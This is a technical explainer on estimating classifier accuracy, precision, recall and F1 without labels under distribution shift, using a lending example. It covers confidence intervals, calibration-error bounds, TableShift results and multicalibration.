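To get a 95% interval, Kivimäki and colleagues start with the full range of values and repeatedly remove whichever end value is less likely. They stop when the next removal would bring the total probability removed to 5% or more. For the five cases, removing 0 and 1 correct removes 0.6% of the probability, and also removing 2 would bring the total to 6.4%. The interval therefore runs from 2 to 5 correct, or from 40% to 100% accuracy, which is too wide to be useful.

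Even in large windows, the width depends heavily on the metric. For the lender with 5 flagged applicants out of 500, accuracy has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, while recall has one of about 15 points, because recall depends on only eight or nine expected defaulters.

All these intervals assume that the labels are independent given the scores. The expected counts don't need this assumption, because expected values add up whether or not the cases are related. Loans often violate it. If a large employer closes, for instance, many borrowers in the same town may default together. Suppose a lender flags 1,000 applicants, each with a score of 0.8. If the labels are independent, precision has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A correlation of only 0.002 between the outcomes of any two applicants raises it to 2.2 points, so the correct interval is 73% wider.

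### Realised accuracy and long-run accuracy

The interval just described is for the window's realised accuracy. A lender deciding whether to retrain its model is more interested in long-run accuracy, which has a different uncertainty.

Write z for the probability that a decision is correct, A for long-run accuracy, and n for the window size. If the scores are perfectly calibrated and the cases are independent, three variances matter:

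- The realised accuracy varies around the average confidence with a variance of (average of z(1 − z)) / n.
- The average confidence varies around A with a variance of (variance of z) / n.
- The realised accuracy varies around A with a variance of A(1 − A) / n, which on average is the sum of the other two.

In their paper on average confidence, Kivimäki and colleagues bound the second variance by 1/(4n), since no quantity between 0 and 1 can have a variance above 1/4. The bound shrinks as the window grows, so the estimate converges on long-run accuracy. A threshold of 0.5 on calibrated scores tightens the bound to 1/(16n), because z then always lies between 0.5 and 1.

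For a classifier whose decisions have the five probabilities in the example equally often, the standard deviations in a window of 500 cases are:

| Difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Realised accuracy from average confidence | 1.8 points |
| Average confidence from long-run accuracy | 0.5 points |
| Realised accuracy from long-run accuracy | 1.9 points |

With perfect calibration, average confidence estimates long-run accuracy more precisely than accuracy measured with labels on the same window, because measured accuracy also depends on the chance outcomes of individual cases. Fukunaga and Kessell reported this advantage in 1973. With many labelled cases to learn from, their estimate had a lower variance than counting errors on labelled test cases. The lender's classifier is an extreme example because every decision has an 80% chance of being right. Average confidence is therefore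 80% in every window, while measured accuracy varies by chance.

Which interval to use depends on the question. A lender estimating how many wrong decisions last month's batch contains needs the interval in the first row of the table, while a lender checking whether the model has got worse needs the one in the second. Using the first interval for the second purpose would make real declines look like noise.

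### How often the intervals contain the truth

Kivimäki and colleagues tested the Poisson binomial intervals on simulated scores, drawing each label at random with its score as the probability of a positive. They ran 10,000 trials for each window size, from 100 to 1,000 cases, and counted how often the interval contained the realised metric. The 95% and 90% intervals contained it slightly more than 95% and 90% of the time. Some excess is unavoidable because the counts are whole numbers and each interval must hold at least the stated probability. Drawing the labels from the scores guarantees calibration and independence, so the test confirms the arithmetic under ideal conditions.

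The NannyML library has used simpler bands, which its *Calculating Sampling Error* describes as three standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the per-case metric in the reference data, divided by √n. For the lender's classifier, with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a window of 2,000 cases, the band is 2.7 points either way. Only the size of the window affects the width, so two windows of 2,000 cases get the same band even if one has easy cases and the other borderline ones. NannyML acknowledges that the formula assumes independent cases and that time-ordered windows often violate this assumption.

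Kivimäki and colleagues compared the two kinds of interval, again with 10,000 trials per setting. For a fair comparison, they narrowed the library's bands to 1.96 standard errors, the usual width for 95% coverage. In windows of 100 to 500 cases, the Poisson binomial intervals contained the realised accuracy about 95% of the time, both before and after a shift in the scores. The fixed bands contained it much more often, so they were too wide.

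The three variances explain part of the excess. A standard deviation taken from the reference data includes both the randomness of the labels and the variation in z from case to case, but once the window's scores are known, only the labels are still random. For the unshifted scores in that test, including the variation in z would by itself make a band nearly 30% too wide. Fixed bands can also be too narrow. If the lender's next window contained only decisions with a 60% chance of being right, a band based on the reference data would be about 18% too narrow.

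### Error in the calibration map

Both kinds of interval treat the calibrated scores as exact probabilities. In practice, the scores come from a map fitted on a limited number of reference cases, which introduces error that Kivimäki and colleagues leave to future work.

Error in the calibration map can easily be larger than the error from chance in the window's labels. Suppose the lender had only 1,000 reference cases, 500 at each score, and used the observed default rates as its calibrated scores. Each rate would have a standard error of 1.8 points, which would give the estimated accuracy a standard error of about 1.3 points. Chance in the labels of a 2,000-case window adds a standard error of only 0.9 points. An interval that allows only for chance in the labels would contain the realised accuracy about 74% of the time instead of 95%. Larger windows don't help, since they narrow the interval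 but leave the error in the map unchanged. Averaging over many windows doesn't help either, because every window uses the same map and the estimates are all off in the same direction.

More reference data would reduce this error, but only for cases like those in the reference data. With the lender's original scores, CBPE estimates an accuracy of 80% for the next 2,000 applicants, half of them flagged, with a 95% interval from 78.2% to 81.8%. But nine in ten of those applicants are now self-employed. The model classifies 70% of self-employed applicants and 90% of salaried applicants correctly, so its long-run accuracy on the new mix is 72%.

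## How calibration error limits the error of the estimate

The lender's CBPE estimate of 80% accuracy is 8 points too high for the new applicants because the scores are miscalibrated on the production data. With so many more self-employed applicants, the default rate is now 72% among applicants scored 0.8 and 28% among applicants scored 0.2. Both scores are off by 8 points, so the ECE on the production data is also 8 points. Białek and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of a metric like accuracy can never be larger than this ECE.

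### The bound and its proof

The theorem covers any metric that averages a value between 0 and 1 over all cases. It applies to long-run values, so in a single window the realised metric can differ from the estimate by more than the theorem's limit because of chance.

Let P(v) be the share of production cases with raw score v, and c(v) the calibrated score they receive. Let the gap g(v) be the true share of positives among those cases minus c(v), so it is positive where the calibrated score is too low. As before, m(decision, 1) and m(decision, 0) are the values a case contributes if it is positive or negative, respectively.

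All cases with raw score v get the same decision, and a share c(v) + g(v) of them are positive. Their true average contribution is therefore

(c(v) + g(v)) × m(decision, 1) + (1 − c(v) − g(v)) × m(decision, 0)

The estimate uses the same expression without g(v). Subtracting one from the other and averaging over all scores leaves

true metric − estimate = Σ P(v) × g(v) × [m(decision, 1) − m(decision, 0)]

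The bracket always lies between −1 and 1. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

|true metric − estimate| ≤ Σ P(v) × |g(v)| = ECE on the production data

Białek and colleagues write "=" where the triangle inequality gives "≤". The equality fails whenever positive and negative terms cancel, but their conclusion still follows because it requires only an upper bound.

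The proof assumes nothing about how the production data differ from the reference data. It holds under covariate shift, label shift and concept shift because g(v) includes any effect of the shift on the scores.

The theorem refers to the calibration error of the calibrated scores, but the proof adds up the gaps over raw scores, and the two can differ if the calibration map merges scores. Suppose half of all cases have a raw score of 0.4 and half have 0.6, 10% of the first group and 90% of the second are positive, and the map turns both scores into 0.5. Half of all cases are positive, so the calibrated scores have an ECE of zero. A classifier that flags the cases with a raw score of 0.6 is right 90% of the time, but its estimated accuracy is 50%, so the bound fails. Grouping by raw score gives an ECE of 40 points, and the bound holds. Isotonic regression often merges neighbouring scores, so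 its users should check that no merged group contains scores on both sides of the threshold. Kivimäki and colleagues rule out the problem in their proofs by requiring that cases with the same score always get the same decision.

### When gaps add up and when they cancel

For accuracy, the bracket is 1 for flagged cases and −1 for passed ones. The error therefore depends on only two numbers:

- d₊ is the sum of P(v) × g(v) over the flagged scores. It is the true share of all cases that are true positives, minus the estimated share.
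- d₋ is the same sum over the passed scores, and so the true share of false negatives minus the estimated share.

The true accuracy minus the estimate is d₊ − d₋. For the lender, half the applicants are at each score, so d₊ is 0.5 × (−0.08) = −0.04 and d₋ is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04. Flagged applicants default less often than their scores imply, and passed applicants default more often. Both differences push the true accuracy below the estimate, so the error is −0.04 − 0.04 = −0.08, the largest in magnitude possible for this ECE.

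Overconfident scores typically have this effect. The accuracy error equals the ECE whenever the predicted probability of being right is too high at every score or too low at every score.

Now suppose that the applicants stay the same but a recession raises default rates by 8 points at both scores, to 88% and 28%. The ECE is again 8 points, but d₊ and d₋ are both 0.04, so the accuracy estimate is exactly right. Mistakes among flagged applicants fall by as much as mistakes among passed applicants rise.

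| Metric | Estimate | True value after the advertising to traders | True value after the recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 72% | 88% |
| Recall | 80% | 72% | 75.9% |
| F1 | 80% | 72% | 81.5% |

Gaps can also cancel among the flagged cases if some of their scores are too high and others too low, so an estimate can be right without calibration at every score. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) defines a weaker form of calibration based on this fact. It requires that the expected loss a decision-maker computes from the predictions equal the true loss, which the paper calls "accurate loss estimation".

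*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that fits threshold decisions more closely than ECE. This measure, Cutoff Calibration Error, sums the signed gaps, weighted by P(v), over each interval of scores and takes the largest absolute total. It is never larger than the ECE. The flagged scores form one interval and the passed scores another, so neither d₊ nor d₋ can exceed it in absolute value, and the accuracy error is at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error. With labelled data, it is also easier to estimate than ECE because it doesn't require estimating the share of positives at each individual score.

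For metrics on another scale, the bound grows with the range of the values. If a false positive costs 1 unit and a false negative costs 10, the error in the average cost is at most ten times the ECE. The lender expects a cost of 1.1 units per applicant, but the true figure after the advertising campaign is 1.54. Passed applicants account for 0.40 of the extra 0.44 units, although the gap is 8 points at both scores.

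### Precision needs a looser bound

Białek and colleagues say their theorem covers precision. Precision is an average over flagged cases only, so the theorem applies to it if the calibration error is computed on those cases, but not if the ECE of the whole production data is used.

Let Q be the share of cases that the classifier flags. The error in the estimated share of true positives is d₊, and precision divides that share by Q, so

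true precision − estimate = d₊ / Q

The error can therefore be as large as ECE / Q. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of cases, their scores are 30 points too high, and all other scores are exactly right. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, but the precision estimate is 30 points too high. Rossellini and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for any interval of scores. The average gap inside the interval is at most the Cutoff Calibration Error divided by the share of cases in it.

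A lender that flags few applicants needs very good calibration to rely on estimated precision. Suppose the lender flags 10% of applicants, estimates a precision of 80%, and would withdraw the model at 70%. If the ECE is 1 point, all of it among flagged applicants, the true precision could be as low as 70%.

### Errors in recall and F1

Białek and colleagues say that their bound isn't guaranteed for metrics such as F1, and they offer no replacement. But the errors in recall and F1 can be written in terms of d₊ and d₋.

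Let T̂ be the estimated share of all cases that are true positives, and P̂ the estimated prevalence, which is the average calibrated score. The true share of true positives is T̂ + d₊, and the true prevalence is P̂ + d₊ + d₋. True recall, r, is the ratio of the two, so

r × (P̂ + d₊ + d₋) = T̂ + d₊

Estimated recall is T̂ / P̂. Dividing both sides by P̂ and rearranging gives

r − estimated recall = [(1 − r)d₊ − r·d₋] / P̂

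F1 is twice the share of true positives divided by the sum of the prevalence and Q. True F1, written F, therefore satisfies

F × (P̂ + d₊ + d₋ + Q) = 2(T̂ + d₊)

and the same steps lead to

F − estimated F1 = [(2 − F)d₊ − F·d₋] / (P̂ + Q)

The ECE is at least |d₊| + |d₋|, which gives an upper limit for each metric:

| Metric | True value − estimate | Upper limit on the size of the error |
|---|---|---|
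| Accuracy | d₊ − d₋ | ECE |
| Precision | d₊ / Q | ECE / Q |
| Recall | [(1 − r)d₊ − r·d₋] / P̂ | ECE / P̂ |
| F1 | [(2 − F)d₊ − F·d₋] / (P̂ + Q) | 2 × ECE / (P̂ + Q) |

Recall and F1 estimates are most sensitive to calibration error when positives are rare. For example, the lender flags 1% of applicants, who each score 0.7, and passes the other 99%, who each score 0.01, so the estimated prevalence is 1.69%. If 2% of the passed applicants default instead of 1%, the ECE and the error in estimated accuracy are both just under 1 percentage point, and precision is unaffected. But there are twice as many missed defaulters as estimated, so true recall is 26.1% instead of the estimated 41.4%, and true F1 is 38.0% instead of the estimated 52.0%.

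The recall estimate is still correct when the estimated numbers of true positives and false negatives are off by the same proportion, because recall depends only on their ratio. This happens, for example, if there are 20% more of each than the scores imply.

### Calibration error and estimation error on TableShift

Kivimäki and colleagues measured both kinds of error on TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). It has 15 binary classification tasks, each with one test set that resembles the training data and another that differs from it in a known respect, such as region or type of school. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which the accuracy of well-tuned models differed significantly between the two test sets. They note that real shifts are nearly always mixed, so these tasks are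 not tests of pure covariate shift.

Seven of the tasks were inaccessible or required special credentials. For each of the other eight, Kivimäki and colleagues trained an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. They then drew 1,000 samples of 500 cases from each test set and applied CBPE to every sample. They measured calibration error with bins of equal size. These are the results on the shifted test sets, in percentage points:

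| Task | Calibration error | Accuracy error | Precision error | Recall error | F1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 31.9 | 31.6 | 37.5 | 0.14 | 26.2 |
| Hypertension | 14.8 | 6.21 | 11.4 | 6.38 | 0.08 |
| Income | 5.71 | 1.69 | 6.13 | 5.46 | 0.30 |
| Hospital readmission | 4.05 | 1.94 | 2.80 | 2.18 | 0.18 |
| Diabetes | 3.87 | 3.63 | 2.71 | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| College Scorecard | 3.52 | 0.05 | 2.84 | 1.08 | 0.59 |
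| Food stamps | 1.96 | 1.60 | 3.11 | 3.50 | 3.38 |
| Unemployment | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

The paper labels these errors "mean absolute error", but they seem to be the absolute value of the mean error, so overestimates and underestimates cancel across samples. On the unshifted ASSISTments data, the reported accuracy error is 0.01 points, and two standard deviations equal 1.0 point. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the mean absolute error would be about 0.4 points, not 0.01. The paper's appendix also lists negative values under the same label, and a mean absolute error can't be negative.

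The table therefore shows systematic error, the kind that calibration error limits. The estimate for a single window can be much further off. On the shifted unemployment data, the average recall error is 0.74 points, but the spread is 15 points either way because only about 26 of 500 cases are positive.

Across all 16 test sets, shifted and unshifted, the accuracy error never exceeds the calibration error (ECE). ECE alone does not bound the precision error, which exceeds it in nine of the sets. Some of those differences are small enough to be noise, but not the one on the shifted ASSISTments data, where the precision error is 37.5 points and the ECE is 31.9.

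### Two test sets worked through

The ASSISTments task is to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Students answered 69.5% of questions correctly in the unshifted test set and 43.7% in the shifted one, which comes from different schools. The model still predicted that students would answer correctly in most of the shifted cases. Its accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6%, while CBPE estimated it at about 90%.

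True recall was 99.4% and true precision 51.3%, so the model flagged 0.437 × 0.994 / 0.513, or about 85%, of the cases. The precision error of 37.5 points implies that d₊ is −0.375 × 0.85, or about −0.318. The accuracy error of 31.6 points implies that d₋ is only about −0.002. Nearly all the calibration error was therefore among flagged cases, whose scores were far too high.

The formulas predict the rest of the row from these two numbers. The calibration error should be at least 0.318 + 0.002, or about 32 points, and the published figure is 31.9. The predicted F1 error is 26.1 points, against a published 26.2. The predicted recall error is below 0.1 points, against a published 0.14, a difference that rounding in the published figures can explain. The recall error is so small because its formula multiplies d₊ by 1 − r, which is 0.006 here. The model flags 85% of cases, so it misses hardly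 any positives, whether or not its scores are calibrated.

The hypertension data show the opposite pattern. Positives rose from 40.2% of cases to 58.4%, and the published errors are consistent with scores that were too low on both sides of the threshold, with d₊ about 0.042 and d₋ about 0.105. These two terms almost cancel in the F1 formula, so the F1 estimate was off by less than 0.1 points, even though the calibration error was nearly 15 points and the precision estimate was off by 11.

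### How closely the two errors are correlated

Kivimäki and colleagues report the correlation between calibration error and estimation error for each metric. It is very high for accuracy and precision, and low for recall. But the shifted ASSISTments data have more than twice the calibration error of any other test set, so they weigh heavily in the result. Recomputing the correlations from the published figures without that one test set changes two of them completely:

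| Metric | All 16 test sets | Without shifted ASSISTments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.960 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.983 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.199 | 0.85 |
| F1 | 0.873 | −0.11 |

The link between calibration error and estimation error is robust for accuracy and precision. A single model that flagged almost everything accounts for both the low correlation for recall and the high correlation for F1. Among the other 15 test sets, calibration error has no clear relationship with F1 error. On the shifted hypertension, income and hospital data, F1 errors were 0.3 points or less despite calibration errors of 4 to 15 points. A good F1 estimate is therefore weak evidence that the scores are calibrated, and other metrics computed from the same scores may be far off.

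### The bound needs labels

To use any of these limits, the lender needs to know the ECE on the production data. Measuring it directly requires production labels, and a lender with enough of those could measure accuracy directly instead.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) present a similar result in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*. They observed that two neural networks trained on the same data disagree on unlabelled cases about as often as they are wrong, and proved that, on average, the difference between the disagreement rate and the error rate is at most a form of calibration error. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) call this approach circular, because the calibration error has to be measured on the same data whose labels are missing. They also found that groups of networks are less well calibrated where their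 members disagree more, which is where a reliable estimate would be most useful.

Unlabelled data cannot show how large the calibration error is without further assumptions. In the recession example, the applications would look the same to the lender whether the ECE was zero or 8 points. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) offers an estimator that needs no production labels, but it assumes that only the class shares have changed.

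The ECE on the reference data can't replace the ECE in production, since the lender's is zero on the reference data and 8 points in production. Fitting a calibration map on reference data doesn't solve this. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) gives an example in which such a map makes calibration on the new data worse.

A low reference ECE also does not show which models will stay well calibrated after a shift. Of the eight TableShift models, the hospital readmission model had the highest calibration error on unshifted data, at 3.02 points, and its error rose only to 4.05 on the shifted data. The ASSISTments model had the second lowest, at 0.26 points, and its error rose to 31.9.

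## When the estimate is unbiased under covariate shift

If the production ECE were zero, the previous section's bound on the error in the estimated accuracy would also be zero. The lender can't measure that ECE without labels, but it can work out which shifts would leave the ECE at zero and which would make the scores miscalibrated but still leave the accuracy estimate correct.

### Calibration on the production data is enough

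As before, let z be the estimated probability that a decision is correct. It equals the calibrated score for a flagged case and one minus the score for a passed case. If the scores are calibrated on the production data, a share z of the decisions at each score is correct. Averaging over the production scores gives

long-run accuracy = production average of P(correct | score) = production average of z

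Each case in a window comes from the production data, so the expected value of its z is the long-run accuracy. The mean of z over the window has the same expected value, so average confidence is unbiased. This holds even if the cases aren't independent.

An unbiased estimate could still be far off in any one window. If the cases are independent, though, the variance of average confidence over a window of n cases is at most 1/(16n) for a threshold of 0.5. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the estimate differs from the long-run accuracy by more than ε is then at most 1/(16nε²). For 2,000 cases and an ε of 3 percentage points, the chance is at most 3.5%. It falls to zero as the window grows for any ε > 0, so average confidence is also consistent.

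The same argument shows that the expected count in each cell of the confusion matrix is unbiased, if the scores for the positive class are calibrated and not just the confidence. Recall and F1 are ratios of uncertain counts, so estimates of them can be slightly biased in small windows, though they are still consistent.

The proof does not require a good classifier. If half of the production applicants defaulted, a model that gave every applicant a score of 0.5 would have 50% accuracy, and the estimate of that accuracy would be unbiased.

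### Why calibration on the reference data is not enough

Under covariate shift, the probability of default given an applicant's inputs, P(Y = 1 | x), stays the same. Calibration depends on P(Y = 1 | score), which is an average over all the inputs that share a score:

P_production(Y = 1 | score = s) = Σ P_production(x | score = s) × P(Y = 1 | x)

The last factor is fixed, but the mix of inputs behind each score can change. At a score of 0.8, the share of self-employed applicants rose from 50% to 90%, so the default rate fell from 80% to 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%. At a score of 0.2, the default rate rose from 20% to 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%. At both scores, 72% of decisions are now correct, but CBPE still uses the old rates and estimates 80%.

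Since the distribution of scores hasn't changed, any method that uses only the scores and the reference labels must give the same answer after the advertising campaign as before it. Fitting a new calibration map to the reference data wouldn't help either, since the lender's scores already match those data exactly. A method has to use the inputs to detect the problem.

### The bias is a covariance

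Let q(x) be the true probability that the decision on input x is correct, and let the residual be

e(x) = z − q(x)

The residual is positive where the classifier does worse than its score implies. If the scores are calibrated on the reference data, the residuals average zero at each score there. The bias of the accuracy estimate is the average residual on the production data. As long as every production input can also occur in the reference data, weighting reference cases by the density ratio w(x) turns a reference average into a production average:

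bias = reference average of w(x) × e(x)

Now take one score at a time. The residuals at that score average zero, so the average of w × e is simply the covariance of w and e. Adding up over the scores gives

bias = Σ P_reference(score = s) × Cov(w, e | score = s)

The estimate is too high if, among cases with the same score, those the classifier performs worse on have become more common.

This also shows how much of a change in accuracy average confidence can detect. The true change is the covariance of w and q over all reference cases, and q = z − e, so

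change in accuracy = Cov(w, z) − Cov(w, e)

Average confidence changes by Cov(w, z), so it reflects any shift towards cases with lower confidence, but it leaves out Cov(w, e), which is the bias. For the lender, z is 0.8 for every applicant, so Cov(w, z) is zero and CBPE misses the entire drop.

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

|bias| ≤ (standard deviation of w) × (standard deviation of e)

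When the scores are calibrated on the reference data, the variance of e is the grouping loss, which measures how much the true probability varies among cases with the same score. The lender's grouping loss is 0.01, so e has a standard deviation of 0.1. The density ratio is 0.2 or 1.8, equally often, so its standard deviation is 0.8. The bound is the product of the two standard deviations, 0.08, which equals the full error. It is exact here because the self-employed have both the higher density ratio and the higher residual.

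Other mixes of applicants give other errors:

| Self-employed share of production | Standard deviation of w | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 88% | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 78% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 72% | 80% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 70% | 80% |

In other cases the bias is far below the bound. Suppose the campaign had tripled the share of applicants from one city, and those applicants defaulted as often as other applicants with the same score. The density ratio would vary a lot, but its covariance with the residual would be zero.

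Conversely, a large shift can bias the estimate even when the grouping loss is tiny. Suppose 1% of the cases at some score belong to a type on which the classifier is 30 points less accurate than the score implies. The grouping loss at that score is only 0.0009, but if the type grows to 20% of the cases at that score, the estimate there will be nearly 6 points too high.

The lender could estimate the standard deviation of w from unlabelled applications. The grouping loss is harder to bound, because the method described earlier for estimating it gives only a lower bound, and a limit on the error requires an upper one. At a calibrated score s, the variance of the true probabilities can't exceed s(1 − s), which is 0.16 at both of the lender's scores. The standard deviation of e is then at most 0.4, and the bias is at most 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. This limit is of little use, since it places the accuracy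 between 48% and 100%.

### Scores that equal the true probabilities

If z equals q(x) for every input, all the residuals are zero and no covariate shift within the range of the reference data can bias the estimate. The lender could achieve this by scoring the two groups separately, replacing 0.8 with 0.9 for the salaried and 0.7 for the self-employed, and 0.2 with 0.1 for the salaried and 0.3 for the self-employed. CBPE would then estimate an accuracy of 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%, which is correct.

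With real data, nobody can confirm that the scores equal the true probabilities, though a flexible classifier with plenty of data may come close. The paper that proves average confidence is unbiased also reports a simulation that shows how much this closeness matters. It used seven types of classifier, trained on artificial data with two features. In one version of the data, the best boundary between the classes was a straight line. In the other, the positives clustered around a circle. Some regions were easy to predict and others hard, and raising the share of hard cases from 20% to 60% created the covariate shift.

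They trained each classifier on 100,000 cases and recalibrated it with isotonic regression on 25,000 more, all with 20% hard cases. At each level of shift they drew 1,000 windows of 500 cases and compared average confidence with realised accuracy. For the circular pattern, two of the classifiers gave these results, all in per cent or percentage points:

| Share of hard cases | Logistic regression: accuracy | Calibration error | Estimation error | XGBoost: accuracy | Calibration error | Estimation error |
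|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 92.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 65.8 | 13.9 | 13.6 | 89.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 59.4 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 88.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 51.8 | 27.2 | 26.8 | 87.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Before the shift, the recalibrated logistic regression had the lower calibration error of the two models. But logistic regression can only separate classes with a straight line, so it cannot separate a ring. Its accuracy matches the share of negatives at every level of shift, so it evidently classified every case as negative. About 20% of cases were positive at the start, so a score near 0.2 for every case was well calibrated. When the share of positives rose to 48%, the scores barely changed, and average confidence stayed at about 79%.

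XGBoost could follow the ring, and its accuracy was within half a point of the best achievable at every level. Its estimation error was about 1 point, roughly what chance alone produces in windows of 500 cases. The estimation errors for random forests, nearest neighbours, support vector machines and LightGBM (another tree-based method) were also at or below 1.5 points.

Naive Bayes had the same accuracy as logistic regression at every level, so it too seems to have flagged nobody. At 60% hard cases, its estimation error was 15.4 points, compared with 26.8 for logistic regression. Its average confidence had fallen to about 67%, so its scores reflected nearly half of the drop in accuracy. Two classifiers that make the same decisions can have very different estimation errors, depending on how informative their scores are.

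Logistic regression did better with the straight boundary, where its estimation error was only 1.1 points at 60% hard cases. The random forest had the largest error, 2.9 points, although its accuracy was only 2.3 points below the best achievable. The error depends on how well the scores fit the particular data, so no type of classifier guarantees an accurate estimate.

Across the seven classifiers and four levels of shift, the correlation between calibration error and estimation error was 0.980 for the straight boundary and 0.991 for the circular one. With uncalibrated scores, the correlations were 0.580 and 0.918. The 0.991 depends heavily on logistic regression and naive Bayes, the two classifiers that failed. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.75. In the random forest, for example, calibration error reached 4.1 points while estimation error stayed at 1.5,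 probably because calibration gaps at different scores cancelled out.

Two other methods also estimate accuracy from the scores. One subtracts the drop in average confidence from the accuracy on labelled data. The other chooses a confidence cut-off so that the share of labelled cases above it equals the accuracy on those cases, then reports the share of new cases above the same cut-off. For logistic regression on the ring at 60% hard cases, their errors were at least 26.7 and 32.1 points respectively, because neither method could recover information missing from the scores.

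### Shifts that leave each score's default rate unchanged

The covariance at each score is also zero if w is the same for all inputs that share a score. The shift then changes how often each score occurs, but not the mix of applicants who receive it. Suppose 70% of the lender's applicants scored 0.8 instead of 50%, with salaried and self-employed applicants still equally common at each score. The default rates would remain 80% and 20%, and CBPE's estimate of recall would correctly rise from 80% to 90%.

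The lender can partly check this without labels by comparing the inputs of reference and production applicants who have the same score. In the example, comparing employment status among applicants scored 0.8 would show the change from 50% to 90%. A difference in a feature doesn't prove that the estimate is biased, since the feature may be unrelated to default. But if the lender compares all the features jointly and finds no difference at any score, covariate shift can't be biasing the estimate.

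This requirement is stricter than it needs to be. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the exact condition for the share of positives at a score to stay the same under covariate shift. In this notation, it is

reference average of P(Y = 1 | x) at score s = production average of P(Y = 1 | x) at score s

Expectation consistency holds when the average true probability at each score stays the same, even if the mix of inputs behind that score changes. For example, suppose a classifier has a single input x, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean moves from −0.5 to 0.5. For x between −2 and 2, the score is 1 − 0.25x² and the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. Each score comes from two inputs, such as −1 and 1 for a score of 0.75. The shift makes x = 1 more common relative to x = −1, but both have a true probability of 0.5, so the share of positives at that score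 stays at 0.5. This classifier is badly calibrated before and after the shift. Expectation consistency guarantees calibration in production only if the scores were calibrated on the reference data.

Expectation consistency requires the covariance condition to hold at each score separately. The change in the share of positives at a score equals the covariance of w with P(Y = 1 | x) among reference cases at that score, divided by their average w. If this change is zero at every score, the estimates of all the confusion matrix cells are unbiased. The lender's data don't meet this condition, because the average default probability at a score of 0.8 falls from 80% to 72%.

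Checking the condition requires an estimate of P(Y = 1 | x) for individual inputs. Dong and colleagues get one by training an extra output layer on the classifier, then penalise the classifier during training for differences between the two averages. They tested a small neural network, trained on other kinds of digit images, on photographs of house numbers. Their method reduced its confidence calibration error from 61.9% to 21.5%, while calibration using labels from the new images reduced it to 1.0%. With an error of 21.5%, an accuracy estimate can still be wrong by more than 20 points.

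The approach is also awkward for monitoring because it retrains the classifier the lender wants to evaluate. A lender that trusted its estimates of P(Y = 1 | x) could average them over the flagged and passed applicants without testing the original scores.

### Errors that cancel

An accuracy estimate can be unbiased without expectation consistency, because the covariances at different scores can cancel. Suppose the two groups' default rates at a score of 0.2 were swapped, so that 30% of the salaried and 10% of the self-employed defaulted. The overall default rates in the reference data would still be 80% at a score of 0.8 and 20% at a score of 0.2. After the campaign, the default rate would still be 72% at a score of 0.8, but it would now be 12% at a score of 0.2.

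| Metric | Estimate | True value, original rates | True value, rates swapped at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who default | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| Recall | 80% | 72% | 85.7% |
| F1 | 80% | 72% | 78.3% |

With the swapped rates, the covariance is 0.08 at a score of 0.8 and −0.08 at a score of 0.2. The lender overestimates its accuracy on flagged applicants by 8 points and underestimates it on passed applicants by the same amount. Each group contains half the applicants, so the errors cancel and the overall accuracy estimate is correct, but the precision estimate is still 8 points too high.

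With the original rates, the pattern is reversed, and CBPE gets the overall default rate right but all four performance metrics wrong. A lender that later found that the total number of defaults matched the forecast would therefore have no evidence that its accuracy estimate was sound.

A change in the mix of scores can also stop the errors from cancelling. If 70% of the applicants scored 0.8 and the default rates at each score stayed at their swapped values, the accuracy estimate would be 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.2 percentage points too high.

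### Multicalibration

A more dependable way to make the covariances zero is to require calibration under many different weightings of the reference data. Let H be a family of functions h(x), each of which assigns a weight to every input. Białek and colleagues call a classifier α-approximately multicalibrated with respect to H if, for every h in H,

Σ P(score = v) × |average of h(x) × (Y − v) among cases with score v| ≤ α

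When h(x) = 1 for every case, the condition is ordinary approximate calibration. When h(x) is 1 for the self-employed and 0 for everyone else, it requires approximate calibration among the self-employed.

Their theorem states that if the shift is a covariate shift, the classifier is α-approximately multicalibrated on the reference data, and H contains the density ratio w, then the production ECE is at most α. To prove it, take any score v and any quantity F that depends on a case's inputs and label. Then

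P_reference(v) × reference average of w(x)F at score v = P_production(v) × production average of F at score v

The left side adds up p_reference(x) × w(x) × (average F at x) over the inputs with score v. By definition, p_reference(x) × w(x) is p_production(x). The average of F at each x is the same in both datasets because covariate shift does not change P(Y | x). This gives the right side.

If we set F = Y − v, take absolute values and sum over all the scores, the right side becomes the production ECE. The left side becomes the quantity in the definition of multicalibration with h = w, which is at most α. The production ECE is therefore at most α, and so is the error in estimated accuracy.

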